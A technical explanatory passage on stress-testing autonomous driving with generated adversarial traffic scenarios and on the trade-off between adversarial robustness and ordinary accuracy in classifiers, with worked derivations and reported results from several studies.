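For traffic, the natural limit is how far other drivers may depart from ordinary behaviour. Let y be a path that another vehicle might take and f(y) its probability in ordinary traffic, also called the traffic prior. Let J(y) be the ego vehicle's return, which is its total reward for making progress minus penalties for crashing or leaving the road. The tester wants a new distribution, g, that makes the average return as low as possible without moving too far from f. She measures the distance between them with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when g equals f. The problem is then to

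minimise Σ g(y) J(y), subject to Σ g(y) ln[g(y)/f(y)] ≤ δ and Σ g(y) = 1.

To solve it, attach a price τ to the limit on divergence and a price λ to the requirement that the probabilities add up to one. This gives a single expression to minimise:

Σ g(y) J(y) + τ × (Σ g(y) ln[g(y)/f(y)] − δ) + λ × (Σ g(y) − 1).

At the minimum, a small change in any g(y) makes no difference, so the derivative is zero for every path:

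J(y) + τ × (ln[g(y)/f(y)] + 1) + λ = 0.

Only J and the logarithm depend on y. Rearranging gives

g(y) = f(y) × exp(−J(y)/τ) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) uses this formula in a training system called ADV-0. The price τ is known as the temperature, and a stricter limit δ means a higher temperature.

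In an invented example, another vehicle has three possible paths:

| Path | Probability in ordinary traffic | Ego vehicle's return J | Probability at τ = 10 | Probability at τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in its lane | 90% | 10 | 81.2% | 0.4% |
| Cuts in close, so the ego vehicle must brake | 9% | 6 | 12.1% | 0.3% |
| Swerves into the ego vehicle | 1% | −10 | 6.7% | 99.3% |

For the swerve at τ = 10, the product is 0.01 × exp(1) = 0.027. Dividing this by the sum of the three products, 0.408, gives 6.7%, so the swerve is almost seven times as common as in ordinary traffic. At τ = 2, nearly every event is a swerve, and the close cut-in is rarer than it is on the road. Very low temperatures are therefore unsuitable for a tester who wants near-misses as well as crashes.

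The traffic prior keeps absurd behaviour rare. If the swerve had a prior probability of one in ten million instead of 1%, it would occur in only 0.14% of tests even at τ = 2. As with importance sampling, a path with a prior probability of zero would never occur.

Adaptive stress testing and projected gradient descent are extreme cases of the same formula. The most probable path under g is the one with the highest value of ln f(y) − J(y)/τ. If J is zero for a crash and very large for anything else, that path is the most likely crash, which adaptive stress testing looks for. When projected gradient descent is used to attack an image classifier, f treats all images within the pixel limit as equally probable and excludes the rest, and J is the negative of the loss. As the temperature τ approaches zero, g concentrates on the image with the highest loss within the limit.

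There are too many possible paths to calculate Z, so ADV-0 draws a set of candidate paths from a generator trained on real traffic and picks one with probability proportional to exp(−J/τ). It leaves out f(y) because common paths already appear more often among the candidates, and including it would count the prior twice. To save time, ADV-0 estimates J by comparing each candidate with the ego vehicle's recent paths instead of running a new simulation.

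This shortcut can only pick one of the candidate paths. With 32 candidates, there is a 72% chance that none of them is the 1% swerve. ADV-0 therefore also trains the generator on pairs of paths, favouring the one with the lower estimated return. The system updates these comparisons as the ego vehicle improves, so the generator can adapt to the vehicle's changing weaknesses.

### Four recent traffic generators

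A collision in a generated scenario isn't much use if nobody could have avoided it. Cui, Liang and colleagues (2026) designed SaFeR to generate only resolvable scenarios, which are dangerous but have at least one available response that avoids the crash.

SaFeR controls one vehicle near the ego vehicle. Twice a second, a network trained on recorded traffic ranks 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning rate by how probable they are. SaFeR keeps the top 20 and picks the one that brings the two vehicles closest together. It avoids any movement that a second network predicts would leave the ego vehicle no way to escape.

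Cui and colleagues tested SaFeR on 1,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of recorded traffic. When the ego vehicle repeated its recorded movements without reacting, 76.1% of the scenarios ended in a collision. When planning software controlled the vehicle and could react, the software solved 86.5% of them. Without SaFeR's check for an escape route, the collision rate rose to 82.7%, but the software solved only 52.7%. A competing method, ADV-BMT, had a collision rate of 91.5% and a solution rate of 32.4%, so a very high collision rate can be a sign of a bad test.

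The car in that test could not brake, so the 76.1% collision rate is not a failure rate for any driving system. The solution rate is more informative, but it depends on the planner. A better planner might solve scenarios that this one couldn't, and this planner also produced some of the second network's training data. The results also depend on how many movements SaFeR considers. With the top 10 instead of the top 20, the collision rate fell to 20.3%. With the top 50, it rose only slightly, to 79.4%, while the mismatch with real driving speeds tripled.

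Most generators start from a recorded scene and change what happens next. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes*, found that this wastes many scenes. In the Waymo dataset, the ego vehicle never moves in 20% of recordings, and 30% begin with no other road user within 10 metres. Their generator, AdvScene, instead changes the initial scene by inserting one vehicle with a position, speed and destination, and then all the vehicles drive normally. Reinforcement learning rewards the generator most for collisions that count as the ego vehicle's fault, less for near-misses, and not at all for other collisions.

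Averaged over 12 combinations of driving models, the ego vehicle came within three seconds of a collision in 5.64% of AdvScene's runs, compared with 1.26% of runs from recorded scenes. Collisions counted as the ego vehicle's fault rose from 0.15% to 0.97%. Some of the increase did not come from learning to generate dangerous scenes, since requiring the ego vehicle to travel more than 25 metres was enough to raise the near-miss rate to 3.62%. The definition of fault is also crude. It covers any collision at the front of the ego vehicle while it is moving faster than 0.5 metres per second, which could include collisions caused by another driver cutting in and braking hard.

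Researchers at the self-driving company Waabi and several universities developed Conditional Flow-VAE, which generates dangerous traffic scenarios without an adversary (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation*). One network compresses an ordinary traffic scene into a short list of numbers. A second network shifts these numbers towards values that represent dangerous scenes, and a decoder turns the result back into vehicle movements. Stopping the shift halfway produces a milder scenario.

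To learn where the dangerous region lies, the system used about 500 real clips of events such as abrupt cut-ins and about 10,000 simulated ones. On held-out real clips, 45.8% of its scenarios were near-misses, compared with 22.9% for the same model without the shift and 30.2% for STRIVE, a method that optimises vehicles to cause collisions. The evaluation set had only about 100 clips, so the advantage over STRIVE is about 15 scenarios. In a separate comparison, training the shift on both real and simulated clips produced more near-misses (up to 58.3%) than training it on only real clips (35.4%) or only simulated ones (39.5%).

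*AnchorDrive* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets a tester describe a dangerous situation in words, such as a car changing lanes and causing a rear-end collision. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro plans the movements step by step, and a language-model reviewer rejects plans that break the rules or don't advance the goal. The language model then picks out a few key positions and times. A diffusion model, which generates paths by gradually removing random noise, then redraws the movements so that they pass near those points but look more like real highway traffic.

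The intended collision occurred in 86% of AnchorDrive's scenarios, and 81% matched the instructions. But the language model also plans the ego vehicle's movements, and may keep it at a steady speed so that the collision happens. AnchorDrive therefore stages crashes without testing a driving system. To test one, a tester would still have to run real driving software in the ego vehicle and see whether it brakes.

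| Generator | What it controls | What drives the ego vehicle in the evaluation | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaFeR | One nearby vehicle's movements | Its recorded path, then planning software | 76.1% collisions on the recorded path; planner solves 86.5% |
| AdvScene | Starting state and destination of one added vehicle | Three driving models | 5.64% near-misses, against 1.26% from recorded scenes |
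| Conditional Flow-VAE | All vehicles' movements after an ordinary start | The generator | 45.8% near-misses, against 22.9% without the shift |
| AnchorDrive | Movements that follow a written instruction | The generator | 86% intended collisions; 81% match the instruction |

These results can't be used to rank the generators. AdvScene's 5.64% and Conditional Flow-VAE's 45.8% both refer to a time to collision under three seconds, but AdvScene tested independent driving models, while Conditional Flow-VAE generated the ego vehicle's behaviour itself. Zhou and colleagues call the lack of standard measures a persistent problem in the field. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reviews 91 studies and lists poor generalisation to underrepresented data among the common limitations, which is a serious weakness in a tool for producing rare events.

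### The Waymo World Model

SaFeR, AdvScene, Conditional Flow-VAE and AnchorDrive all represent traffic as positions and movements on a map. They can test how a car plans its path, but not whether its sensors would detect a lion in the road. The Waymo World Model, announced in February 2026, generates camera images and lidar data, so the driving software can receive a generated scene in the same form as a real one.

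Waymo's model builds on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose generator of interactive 3D environments. Genie 3 was trained on a very large collection of videos, and Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data for its own sensors. This training lets the model generate events that Waymo's cars have never recorded, including a tornado and a flooded cul-de-sac. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what a Waymo car would have sensed in the same place.

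Engineers can control a simulation in three ways:

- **Driving actions:** The ego vehicle can take a different route from the recorded one. Engineers can use this to check whether it could have safely continued instead of yielding, for example.
- **Scene layout:** Engineers can change the road, the traffic lights, and the position and behaviour of other road users.
- **Language:** A written prompt can change the weather or time of day, or create an entire scene.

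Control over driving actions is particularly useful for testing. Methods that reconstruct a scene from recordings have no data for places the sensors never saw, so their images break down when the car leaves its original route. According to Waymo, its model stays realistic and consistent because it can generate the missing parts of the scene.

Waymo supported its claims with sample videos and interactive lidar scenes. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* noted that the announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluations. Outsiders therefore can't tell how closely the generated lidar data match what a real sensor would record, and the most unusual scenes are the hardest to check. If the software fails to detect a generated elephant, the cause could be a flaw in the software or unrealistic generated data. A prompt also doesn't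 specify how likely a scene is, so engineers can't weight the results to estimate a failure rate.

### What a discovered failure proves

A single failure, however rare, disproves a claim that the system never fails under the simulated conditions. If the simulation is repeatable, developers can replay the failure, find its cause and check whether a change fixes it, even if they don't know how common it is.

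The failure may still be irrelevant to real driving, either because the simulator misrepresented the brakes or sensors or because the scenario was impossible to handle safely. It may also be specific to one system. Wu and colleagues found that the weaknesses AdvScene learned to exploit in one driving model did not transfer to others.

Counting failures doesn't show how safe a system is. A search that finds 500 crashes may have found the same mistake 500 times, because it keeps returning to a weakness once it discovers one. If the next version produces only 50 crashes, the software may have improved, or the remaining failures may be harder for that search to find.

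A search that finds no failures is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. Kalra and Paddock's formula for failure-free miles doesn't apply to a search that completes 3,000 runs without a crash, because each run depends on the ones before it. All 3,000 runs may have involved pedestrians stepping into the road, leaving other dangers, such as a truck facing the wrong way, untested.

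## The case that robustness must cost ordinary accuracy

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that adversarial training is useful as data augmentation mainly when data is scarce. It trains a classifier on the most confusing version of each example, which is why one might hope it would be the best possible augmentation. On small training sets, it sometimes raised ordinary accuracy, especially for handwritten digits. The benefit shrank as they added examples, and on the full datasets adversarial training usually lowered ordinary accuracy.

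They argue that this loss may be unavoidable. A classifier maximizes ordinary accuracy by using every cue that correlates with the right answer, however slightly. To be robust, it must ignore any cue that an adversary can reverse. If part of its accuracy comes from such cues, it will lose that part when it becomes robust, however well it is trained.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues prove that the trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy is unavoidable in a simple model. The correct label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The classifier receives one strong feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise, and d weak features, each normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

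With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, each weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it has the right sign 99.87% of the time. The strong feature has the right sign only 95% of the time, so a classifier built for ordinary accuracy will rely on the average.

Now suppose an adversary can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. That is tiny compared with each feature's natural variation, but it can move the mean of every weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03. The weak features then look exactly like those of an input from the other class, and the accuracy of their average falls to 0.13%. The strong feature keeps its sign, because a change of 0.06 can't turn +1 into −1.

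### Deriving the bound

The bound applies to any classifier, including a neural network of any size. Let A be the probability that the classifier's prediction contradicts both kinds of feature when they point to the same label. Let B be the probability that its prediction matches the strong feature when the two kinds conflict.

Without an attack, the weak features come from the distribution for the true label. The strong feature agrees with them with probability p, and the classifier is then wrong if it contradicts both. Otherwise they conflict, and the classifier is wrong if it sides with the strong feature. So

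ordinary error = pA + (1 − p)B.

The attack makes the weak features indicate the wrong label. The classifier is then right if the strong feature is correct and the classifier follows it, or if both kinds of feature are wrong and the classifier predicts the opposite label. Its accuracy against this attack is pB + (1 − p)A, and its robust accuracy can't be higher, because other attacks may do more damage.

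Multiplying the ordinary error by p/(1 − p) gives p²A/(1 − p) + pB. Since p is at least one half, p²/(1 − p) is at least 1 − p, so this product is at least as large as pB + (1 − p)A. A classifier with ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ therefore has

robust accuracy ≤ δp/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95, the multiplier p/(1 − p) is 19. An ordinary error of 1% limits robust accuracy to 19%.

| Ordinary accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
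|---|---|
| 99.5% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

Each point of ordinary accuracy that the developer gives up buys at most 19 points of robust accuracy. The exchange stops at 95%, which a classifier can reach by using only the strong feature. (Robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy, because the adversary is free to leave an input alone.)

### Why more data does not help

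The derivation doesn't involve a training set, so it holds even for a classifier that knows the exact distribution of every feature. In this model, more data lets a classifier estimate the weak features more precisely, which improves its ordinary accuracy but also makes it more dependent on features an adversary can reverse. Tsipras and colleagues show that a standard linear classifier trained on the full distribution has ordinary accuracy above 99% and robust accuracy below 1%, while adversarial training brings both to p.

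People are an obvious counterexample, since they recognise a stop sign whether or not someone has altered its pixels slightly. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models use brittle patterns that people ignore. They add that even if a perfect classifier exists, current models may still owe some of their accuracy to such patterns. This second reply concedes a lot, because it makes the loss depend on current models. (Critics go further and argue that the classes in real image collections are far enough apart for one classifier to be both accurate and robust.)

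The team also measured the loss on CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs in ten classes. Normal training gave an ordinary accuracy of 92.2% and a robust accuracy of 1% or less. The table gives the results of adversarial training with different pixel limits (out of 255).

| Pixel limit | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy, half the images unaltered | Robust accuracy, half the images unaltered |
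|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.6% | 69.9% | 90.1% | 69.1% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 57.8% | 88.3% | 55.6% |
| 8 | 79.6% | 41.9% | 84.7% | 37.6% |

Leaving half the training images unaltered recovers some ordinary accuracy but usually loses a similar amount of robustness. Adversarial training doesn't always reduce ordinary accuracy, though. On handwritten digits, with a small limit on the alterations, it gave 99.4% ordinary accuracy, against 99.3% for normal training.

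### TRADES and the trade-off curve

If the two goals conflict, developers need a way to choose between them. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, designed a training method for this called TRADES. It starts from the fact that a classifier can fail under attack in two ways. It may already be wrong about the unaltered input. Or it may be right, but so close to its decision boundary (where its answer switches from one class to another) that a permitted change pushes the input across. Therefore

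robust error = ordinary error + boundary error.

One TRADES classifier misclassified 11.4% of CIFAR-10 images without an attack. An attack made it misclassify another 39.5%, for a robust error of 50.9%.

This equation doesn't prove that the goals conflict, since both errors could fall together. Zhang and colleagues show a conflict with a toy example. They divide a line into stripes of width ε that alternate between two classes. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has no ordinary error, but an adversary who can move a point by ε can always push it into the next stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that puts every point in the same class has an ordinary error and a robust error of 50% each. The example is a little unfair because the moved point really is in the other class's stripe, so the first classifier is penalised for detecting a real difference.

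For an image x with label y, TRADES minimises

L(f(x), y) + β × max L(f(x), f(x′)),

where f is the classifier's output, L is the loss, and the maximum covers every altered image x′ within the permitted limit. (The paper writes β as 1/λ.) The first term is the loss from normal training. The second is large if a small change to the image greatly changes the output.

At each training step, the software adds faint random noise to the image, because the gradient of the second term is zero at the unaltered image. It then uses projected gradient steps to find the x′ that changes the output most, and updates the classifier to reduce both terms. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) criticizes the second term for pulling the two outputs together even when the classifier is wrong about the original image.

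Raising β moves the classifier along the trade-off curve. These are results for a relatively small network on CIFAR-10:

| β | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Early gains in robustness sacrifice little ordinary accuracy, but later gains sacrifice more. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.8 points and increased robust accuracy by 11.2 points. Raising it from 2 to 5 lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.5 points and increased robust accuracy by only 2.4. On handwritten digits, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered ordinary accuracy by just a quarter of a point.

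A better method can improve the whole trade-off curve. With a larger network and β = 1, TRADES reached 88.6% ordinary and 49.1% robust accuracy, while the best-known earlier form of adversarial training reached 87.3% and 47.0%. So at least some of the earlier loss was avoidable. The second term in TRADES also doesn't use the label, so developers can apply it to unlabelled images. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) says robust self-training, which uses such images, has improved the trade-off, but still calls it hard to handle.

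### Early measurements on text

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) trained classifiers to withstand an attacker who can replace each word with any of up to eight similar ones. A typical film review has about 10³¹ possible versions, too many to check one by one. The researchers instead found the smallest box containing the numerical representations of each word's permitted substitutes, and calculated the range of outputs these boxes could produce at each layer of the network. This gives an upper limit on the loss over all versions of the review. Training reduces a weighted mix of this limit and the ordinary loss.

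| | Film reviews (IMDB) | Sentence pairs (SNLI) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy, normal training | 89% | 83% |
| Ordinary accuracy, certified training | 81% | 79% |
| Accuracy under attack, normal training | 8% | 41% |
| Accuracy under attack, certified training | 75% | 75% |

The eight-point loss on film reviews may come more from the training method than from any basic conflict between robustness and accuracy. The certified classifier scored only 86% on the reviews it had trained on, and making the network wider or deeper didn't help. Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter limits might. The boxes also contain points that don't correspond to any word, so the training defends against some attacks that can't happen.

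But the study also shows that making a classifier robust can remove useful evidence. The researchers considered making the classifier treat similar words as identical. Because similar words form chains, this would have merged 19,122 of the 50,000 words in its vocabulary into one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

### Early measurements on robots

Losing ordinary accuracy matters more for a robot than on a photograph benchmark, because the robot may crash. A 2021 study concluded that adversarial training wasn't ready for robots. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) tested whether newer methods had changed this. They trained 456 models on three tasks, using larger networks, vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches) and improved training procedures.

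In the driving task, networks trained on summer and winter roads steered a simulated car using camera images. Most normally trained networks completed all 200 summer and winter runs without leaving the road. None of the networks given strong adversarial training could drive safely. The adversarially trained networks also did worse in autumn and at night, conditions absent from their training, so learning to resist tiny pixel changes had not prepared them for a change of season.

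The second task was to recognise hand gestures that switch a robot between modes. A standard network, ResNet-50, scored 93.5% on new images after normal training. When it was trained with a pixel limit of 4, its accuracy fell to 68.6%, while its robust accuracy (measured on separate images) rose from 2.3% to 77.0%.

In the third task, a robot chose among seven movements using lidar. The researchers trained it with a formal guarantee that it would never drive forward into an obstacle, instead of attacking its inputs. Normal training gave 83% to 85% accuracy, depending on network size. The strictest guarantee reduced this to between 52% and 54%, and no network with any guarantee reached the 80% that had proved necessary in earlier tests on a real robot.

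Lechner and colleagues concluded that adversarial training didn't justify the loss in ordinary accuracy, which they wrote in their abstract outweighs the gain in robustness "by an order of magnitude". But in their gesture results, ResNet-50 gained three times as many points of robust accuracy as it lost in ordinary accuracy. The claim makes more sense as they state it later in the paper, where they compare the loss with the few points that the newer methods added.

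Their practical advice still makes sense if attacks are rare. By the risk formula for retraining, if all failures are equally bad, trading ordinary accuracy for robustness in ResNet-50 reduces overall risk only when an attacker alters more than a quarter of the images. If a failure under attack is a hundred times worse than an ordinary failure, the threshold drops to 1 image in 300.

One result in the study suggests that the loss of ordinary accuracy isn't inevitable. The largest vision transformer scored 85.9% on ordinary images with normal training. When trained with a pixel limit of 8 and an improved procedure, it scored 88.9% on ordinary images and 89.7% under attack. That was still below the 94.1% that the best normally trained model scored on ordinary images, but Lechner and colleagues hoped that combining more methods would eventually close the gap.

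### What researchers have found since

The gap has narrowed, but it remains in most image classifiers. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with normally trained networks of the same or a similar design. The average loss of ordinary accuracy ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 points across four benchmarks, and the few robust models that beat their counterparts did so by at most 0.4 points. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the average ordinary accuracy of robust models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024. The comparison is limited because about half the matches use a similar network instead of the same one, and it includes no models newer than 2024. Its results show that developers have seldom avoided a loss, but they don't prove that a loss is necessary.

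Theorists are still divided. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that adversarial training can reduce the ordinary accuracy of a simplified type of transformer, even with unlimited data. More optimistically, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) prove in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* that, if the classifier is flexible enough and the data meets certain conditions, the boundary of the best robust classifier stays close to that of the best ordinary one. The distance between them is at most proportional to the attack limit ε if the ordinary boundary is smooth, and to √ε if it has corners.

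Morris and colleagues say the result of Tsipras and colleagues applies to linear classifiers, but the bound covers every classifier. The two results are compatible. In the model with 10,000 weak features, the centres of the two classes differ by 0.06 in each weak feature, which is exactly the attack limit. Moving a boundary by a distance of order ε can therefore take it from one class to the other.

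### When a rare event erases useful evidence

In the Tsipras model, the adversary can alter every input, whereas rare events affect only a few. Suppose the weak features mislead in a fraction q of cases, and all errors are equally bad. When the strong and weak features conflict, following the strong one is better only if 0.95q exceeds 0.05(1 − q), or q is above 5%. If the rare errors are ten times worse, the threshold falls to about 0.5%. Below the threshold, the best classifier follows the weak features, even though it occasionally fails. A developer who trains for the worst case on every input therefore gives up ordinary accuracy to prevent failures that may be very rare.

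The classifier in this model also can't tell whether an input has been attacked. Many rare events, however, are easy to recognize. A wrong-way driver in clear view looks nothing like normal traffic, so a car can learn to brake for one without changing how it behaves on an ordinary road. A network that is too small or trains badly may still get worse at everyday driving, but that loss doesn't follow from the theorem.

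Fog, darkness and motion blur are harder to classify because they weaken evidence without reversing it. In *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) studied such changes by darkening, brightening or blurring birds in photographs and covering small parts of other images with black squares. With few training images, adversarial training made the classifiers worse even under the attack they had trained for. For the lighting attack, this happened with fewer than about 200 images, and with more the training helped. Their mathematical explanation is that weakening the useful feature brings the classes closer together, so a classifier with few examples relies more on chance differences between them. More data reduces this harm, but it does not reduce the loss in the Tsipras model.

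A generated traffic event comes closest to the Tsipras model when it looks like ordinary traffic at the moment the car has to act. Suppose a vehicle in the next lane drifts 20 centimetres towards the line, and 1 such drift in 1,000 becomes a dangerous cut-in. If the car can't tell which one in time, it has to brake for all 1,000 to avoid every crash. Braking at the first sign of drift would prevent the crash, so the cut-in may still count as a resolvable scenario. Checking that scenarios are resolvable therefore can't rule out a loss in ordinary performance. If the car can safely wait another half-second for the movement to become clear, most of the conflict between avoiding crashes and driving well in ordinary traffic disappears.

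The same distinction applies to rare diseases. Pasting a visible synthetic tumour into a healthy scan adds evidence and changes the correct diagnosis, so a classifier can learn to find it without ignoring anything useful. But some rare cancers may look just like a common harmless cyst. A classifier given only the scan can't catch every such cancer without also flagging harmless cysts for biopsy, however many images it trains on. A blood test that separates the two would help by giving the classifier a new strong feature.

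## The case that the cost comes from limited data and training method

People can still recognise a slightly altered stop sign, so the task itself doesn't seem to force a choice between accuracy and robustness. On this view, networks lose ordinary accuracy in adversarial training most likely because they have too few training examples and the training methods make poor use of them. If so, the loss should shrink as data and methods improve, whereas in the Tsipras model it would remain however much data a developer collected.

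### How far apart the classes are

The Tsipras bound depends on an adversary who can make one class look like another. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether that is possible in standard image collections by searching for the closest pairs of images with different labels. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single brightness value, the same measure used for the attack limit. The table converts their results to brightness levels out of 255.

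| Image collection | Usual attack limit | Closest pair in the training set | Closest pair of a test and a training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 26 | 188 | 207 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 54 | 56 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 8 | 24 | 28 |
| Restricted ImageNet (a subset of classes) | 1 | 46 | 57 |

These figures leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images. An attacker can make two images identical only if they are no more than twice the limit apart. For CIFAR-10, twice the limit is 16 levels, and the closest pair is 54 levels apart.

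CIFAR-10 images with different labels are at least 54 levels apart, so a classifier could be both accurate and robust. One such classifier would hold a complete list of the possible images in each class and give every new image the label of its nearest match. If an attacker changed a photograph by 8 levels, it would still be within 8 levels of an image with the right label and at least 46 levels from any image with a different label, so the classifier would label it correctly. Yang and colleagues prove more generally that if all classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate against every change of up to r. They conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness in image classification is not inherent.

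They acknowledge that they measured particular collections, and that closer pairs may exist but be too rare to appear in a test set. A bigger weakness is that separation is easy to achieve. CIFAR-10 has about 1.1 billion pairs of training images with different labels, and the two images in every pair differ by at least 54 levels in at least one of their 3,072 brightness values. Two photographs of the same horse would probably differ by that much too. If someone shuffled the labels at random, a robust classifier for them would still exist as long as no two images were nearly identical, but no network could learn the shuffled labels of some images by training on the others.

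### Why training may not find the classifier

A classifier that uses only its training images will often be given a cat image that is far from every cat image in the training set. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) calculates how many examples would always be enough for the nearest-match method. With CIFAR-10's image size and separation, the formula gives 37 × 10³⁰⁷². Better methods need far fewer on real photographs, but the paper also proves that for some problems every method needs an enormous number.

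The proof uses a problem like this one. Each input has 26 switches, each set at random to +1 or −1. A fixed table with no pattern assigns one of two labels to each of the 67 million possible settings. The input also has one feature that is very slightly positive for one label and very slightly negative for the other.

An ordinary classifier can use the faint feature to classify every input correctly. An adversary can set that feature to zero, so a robust classifier has to rely on the table. A million training examples reveal at most 1.5% of the table, and no classifier can do better than chance on the rest. Averaged over all possible tables, its robust accuracy is at most 50.7%. The full table would give perfect robust accuracy, but each additional switch doubles the number of examples needed to learn it.

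CIFAR-10 seems to resemble this problem somewhat. Prach and Lampert ranked the directions in which its images vary, from strongest to faintest, and removed the 512 strongest. The remainder contained only about 2% of the variation, yet a normally trained network classified the images with about 85% accuracy. In another test, they removed only the directions between the 16 strongest and the faint ones. Ordinary accuracy was 86%, but robust accuracy was only 35%.

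Tsipras and colleagues say a robust classifier must give up faint patterns like these. The two sides disagree about whether stronger patterns can replace them given enough data. Prach and Lampert found that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set added about five points of certified robust accuracy, which is the accuracy a proof guarantees against every permitted change. Extra computing on the same images helped much less.

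Yang and colleagues also found that the networks had enough capacity but generalised badly. After adversarial training, their CIFAR-10 network was 99.8% accurate on its training images and 83.5% accurate on new ones. Under attack, the figures were 93.5% and 43.5%. The gap was much smaller after normal training, with 100% accuracy on training images and 93.8% on new ones.

They then added dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it can't rely too heavily on any one part. With TRADES on house numbers, dropout raised ordinary accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. The two could not both have risen if the network had already been on the best possible trade-off curve. The gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller, about one point of ordinary accuracy and two of robust accuracy.

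### How a correct example can make predictions worse

Limited data can make ordinary performance worse even when every added example is correct. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, prove this for linear regression, where a prediction is a weighted sum of features. They assume that the correct answers follow a set of true weights exactly, so one model could be both accurate and robust. But there are fewer examples than weights, so many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. The training method picks the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, called the minimum-norm solution.

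An invented case has three features with true weights (0, 4, 1). In ordinary use, the features vary independently around zero, with variances of 1, 0.01 and 1. The ordinary error, or average squared mistake, is then the sum of each feature's variance times the squared error in its weight.

The developer starts with one ordinary example, (0, 0, 1), whose correct label is 1. The smallest-norm fit has weights (0, 0, 1). Only the second weight is wrong. It is too low by 4, but the second feature hardly varies in ordinary use, so the ordinary error is 0.01 × 4² = 0.16.

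Now she adds the example (1, 1, 0), with its correct label of 4. The second feature has a standard deviation of 0.1, so a value of 1 is ten standard deviations from normal and the example is a rare event. The first and second weights must now add up to 4. Splitting the total evenly gives the smallest norm, so the method returns (2, 2, 1).

The second weight is now closer to its true value, but the first, which was exactly right, is now off by 2. The first feature varies a lot in ordinary use, so the ordinary error rises to 1 × 2² + 0.01 × 2² = 4.04, about 25 times what it was before. Predicting zero every time would give an error of 1.16.

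To derive the general result, let e be the true weights minus the old fit and w the true weights minus the new fit. Let v = e − w, which is the part of the old error that the added examples removed, and let Σ be the matrix of feature variances (and covariances, if the features are related). The old ordinary error is eᵀΣe. Substituting e = v + w gives

eᵀΣe = vᵀΣv + 2wᵀΣv + wᵀΣw.

The last term is the new ordinary error. Therefore

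old error − new error = vᵀΣv + 2wᵀΣv.

The first term on the right is the benefit of the added examples and is never negative, but the second can be, because correcting one weight may disturb another. In the example, e is (0, 4, 0), w is (−2, 2, 0) and v is (2, 2, 0). The benefit is 4.04 and the second term is −7.92, so the error rises by 3.88.

For smallest-norm fits, v and w are always at right angles. If all features vary independently and by the same amount, this makes the second term zero, so correct examples can't raise ordinary error. They raise it here because the training method gives all weights equal importance, while errors in the first weight matter a hundred times more in ordinary use.

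More ordinary data would remove the harm. The example (1, 0, 0), with its correct label of 0, gives the first weight, and the three examples together determine all the true weights. Raghunathan and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training reduced ordinary accuracy less as the labelled training set grew.

The developer can also fix the problem without another label. Instead of choosing the smallest weights, she can keep the new predictions as close as possible to the old ones in ordinary use. Since the old fit had zero for both of the first two weights, a and b, this means minimising

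1 × a² + 0.01 × b², subject to a + b = 4.

The solution has a = 0.01b, which gives a = 0.04 and b = 3.96. The new fit handles the rare event correctly, and its error on ordinary inputs is about 0.0016, a hundredth of what it was before she added the example. She needed to know how much each feature varies, which she can measure from unlabelled recordings of ordinary use.

### Robust self-training

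Robust self-training applies the same idea to neural networks:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label a large collection of unlabelled images.
3. Train a new classifier on both sets, penalising it for errors on the original images and on attacked versions of them.

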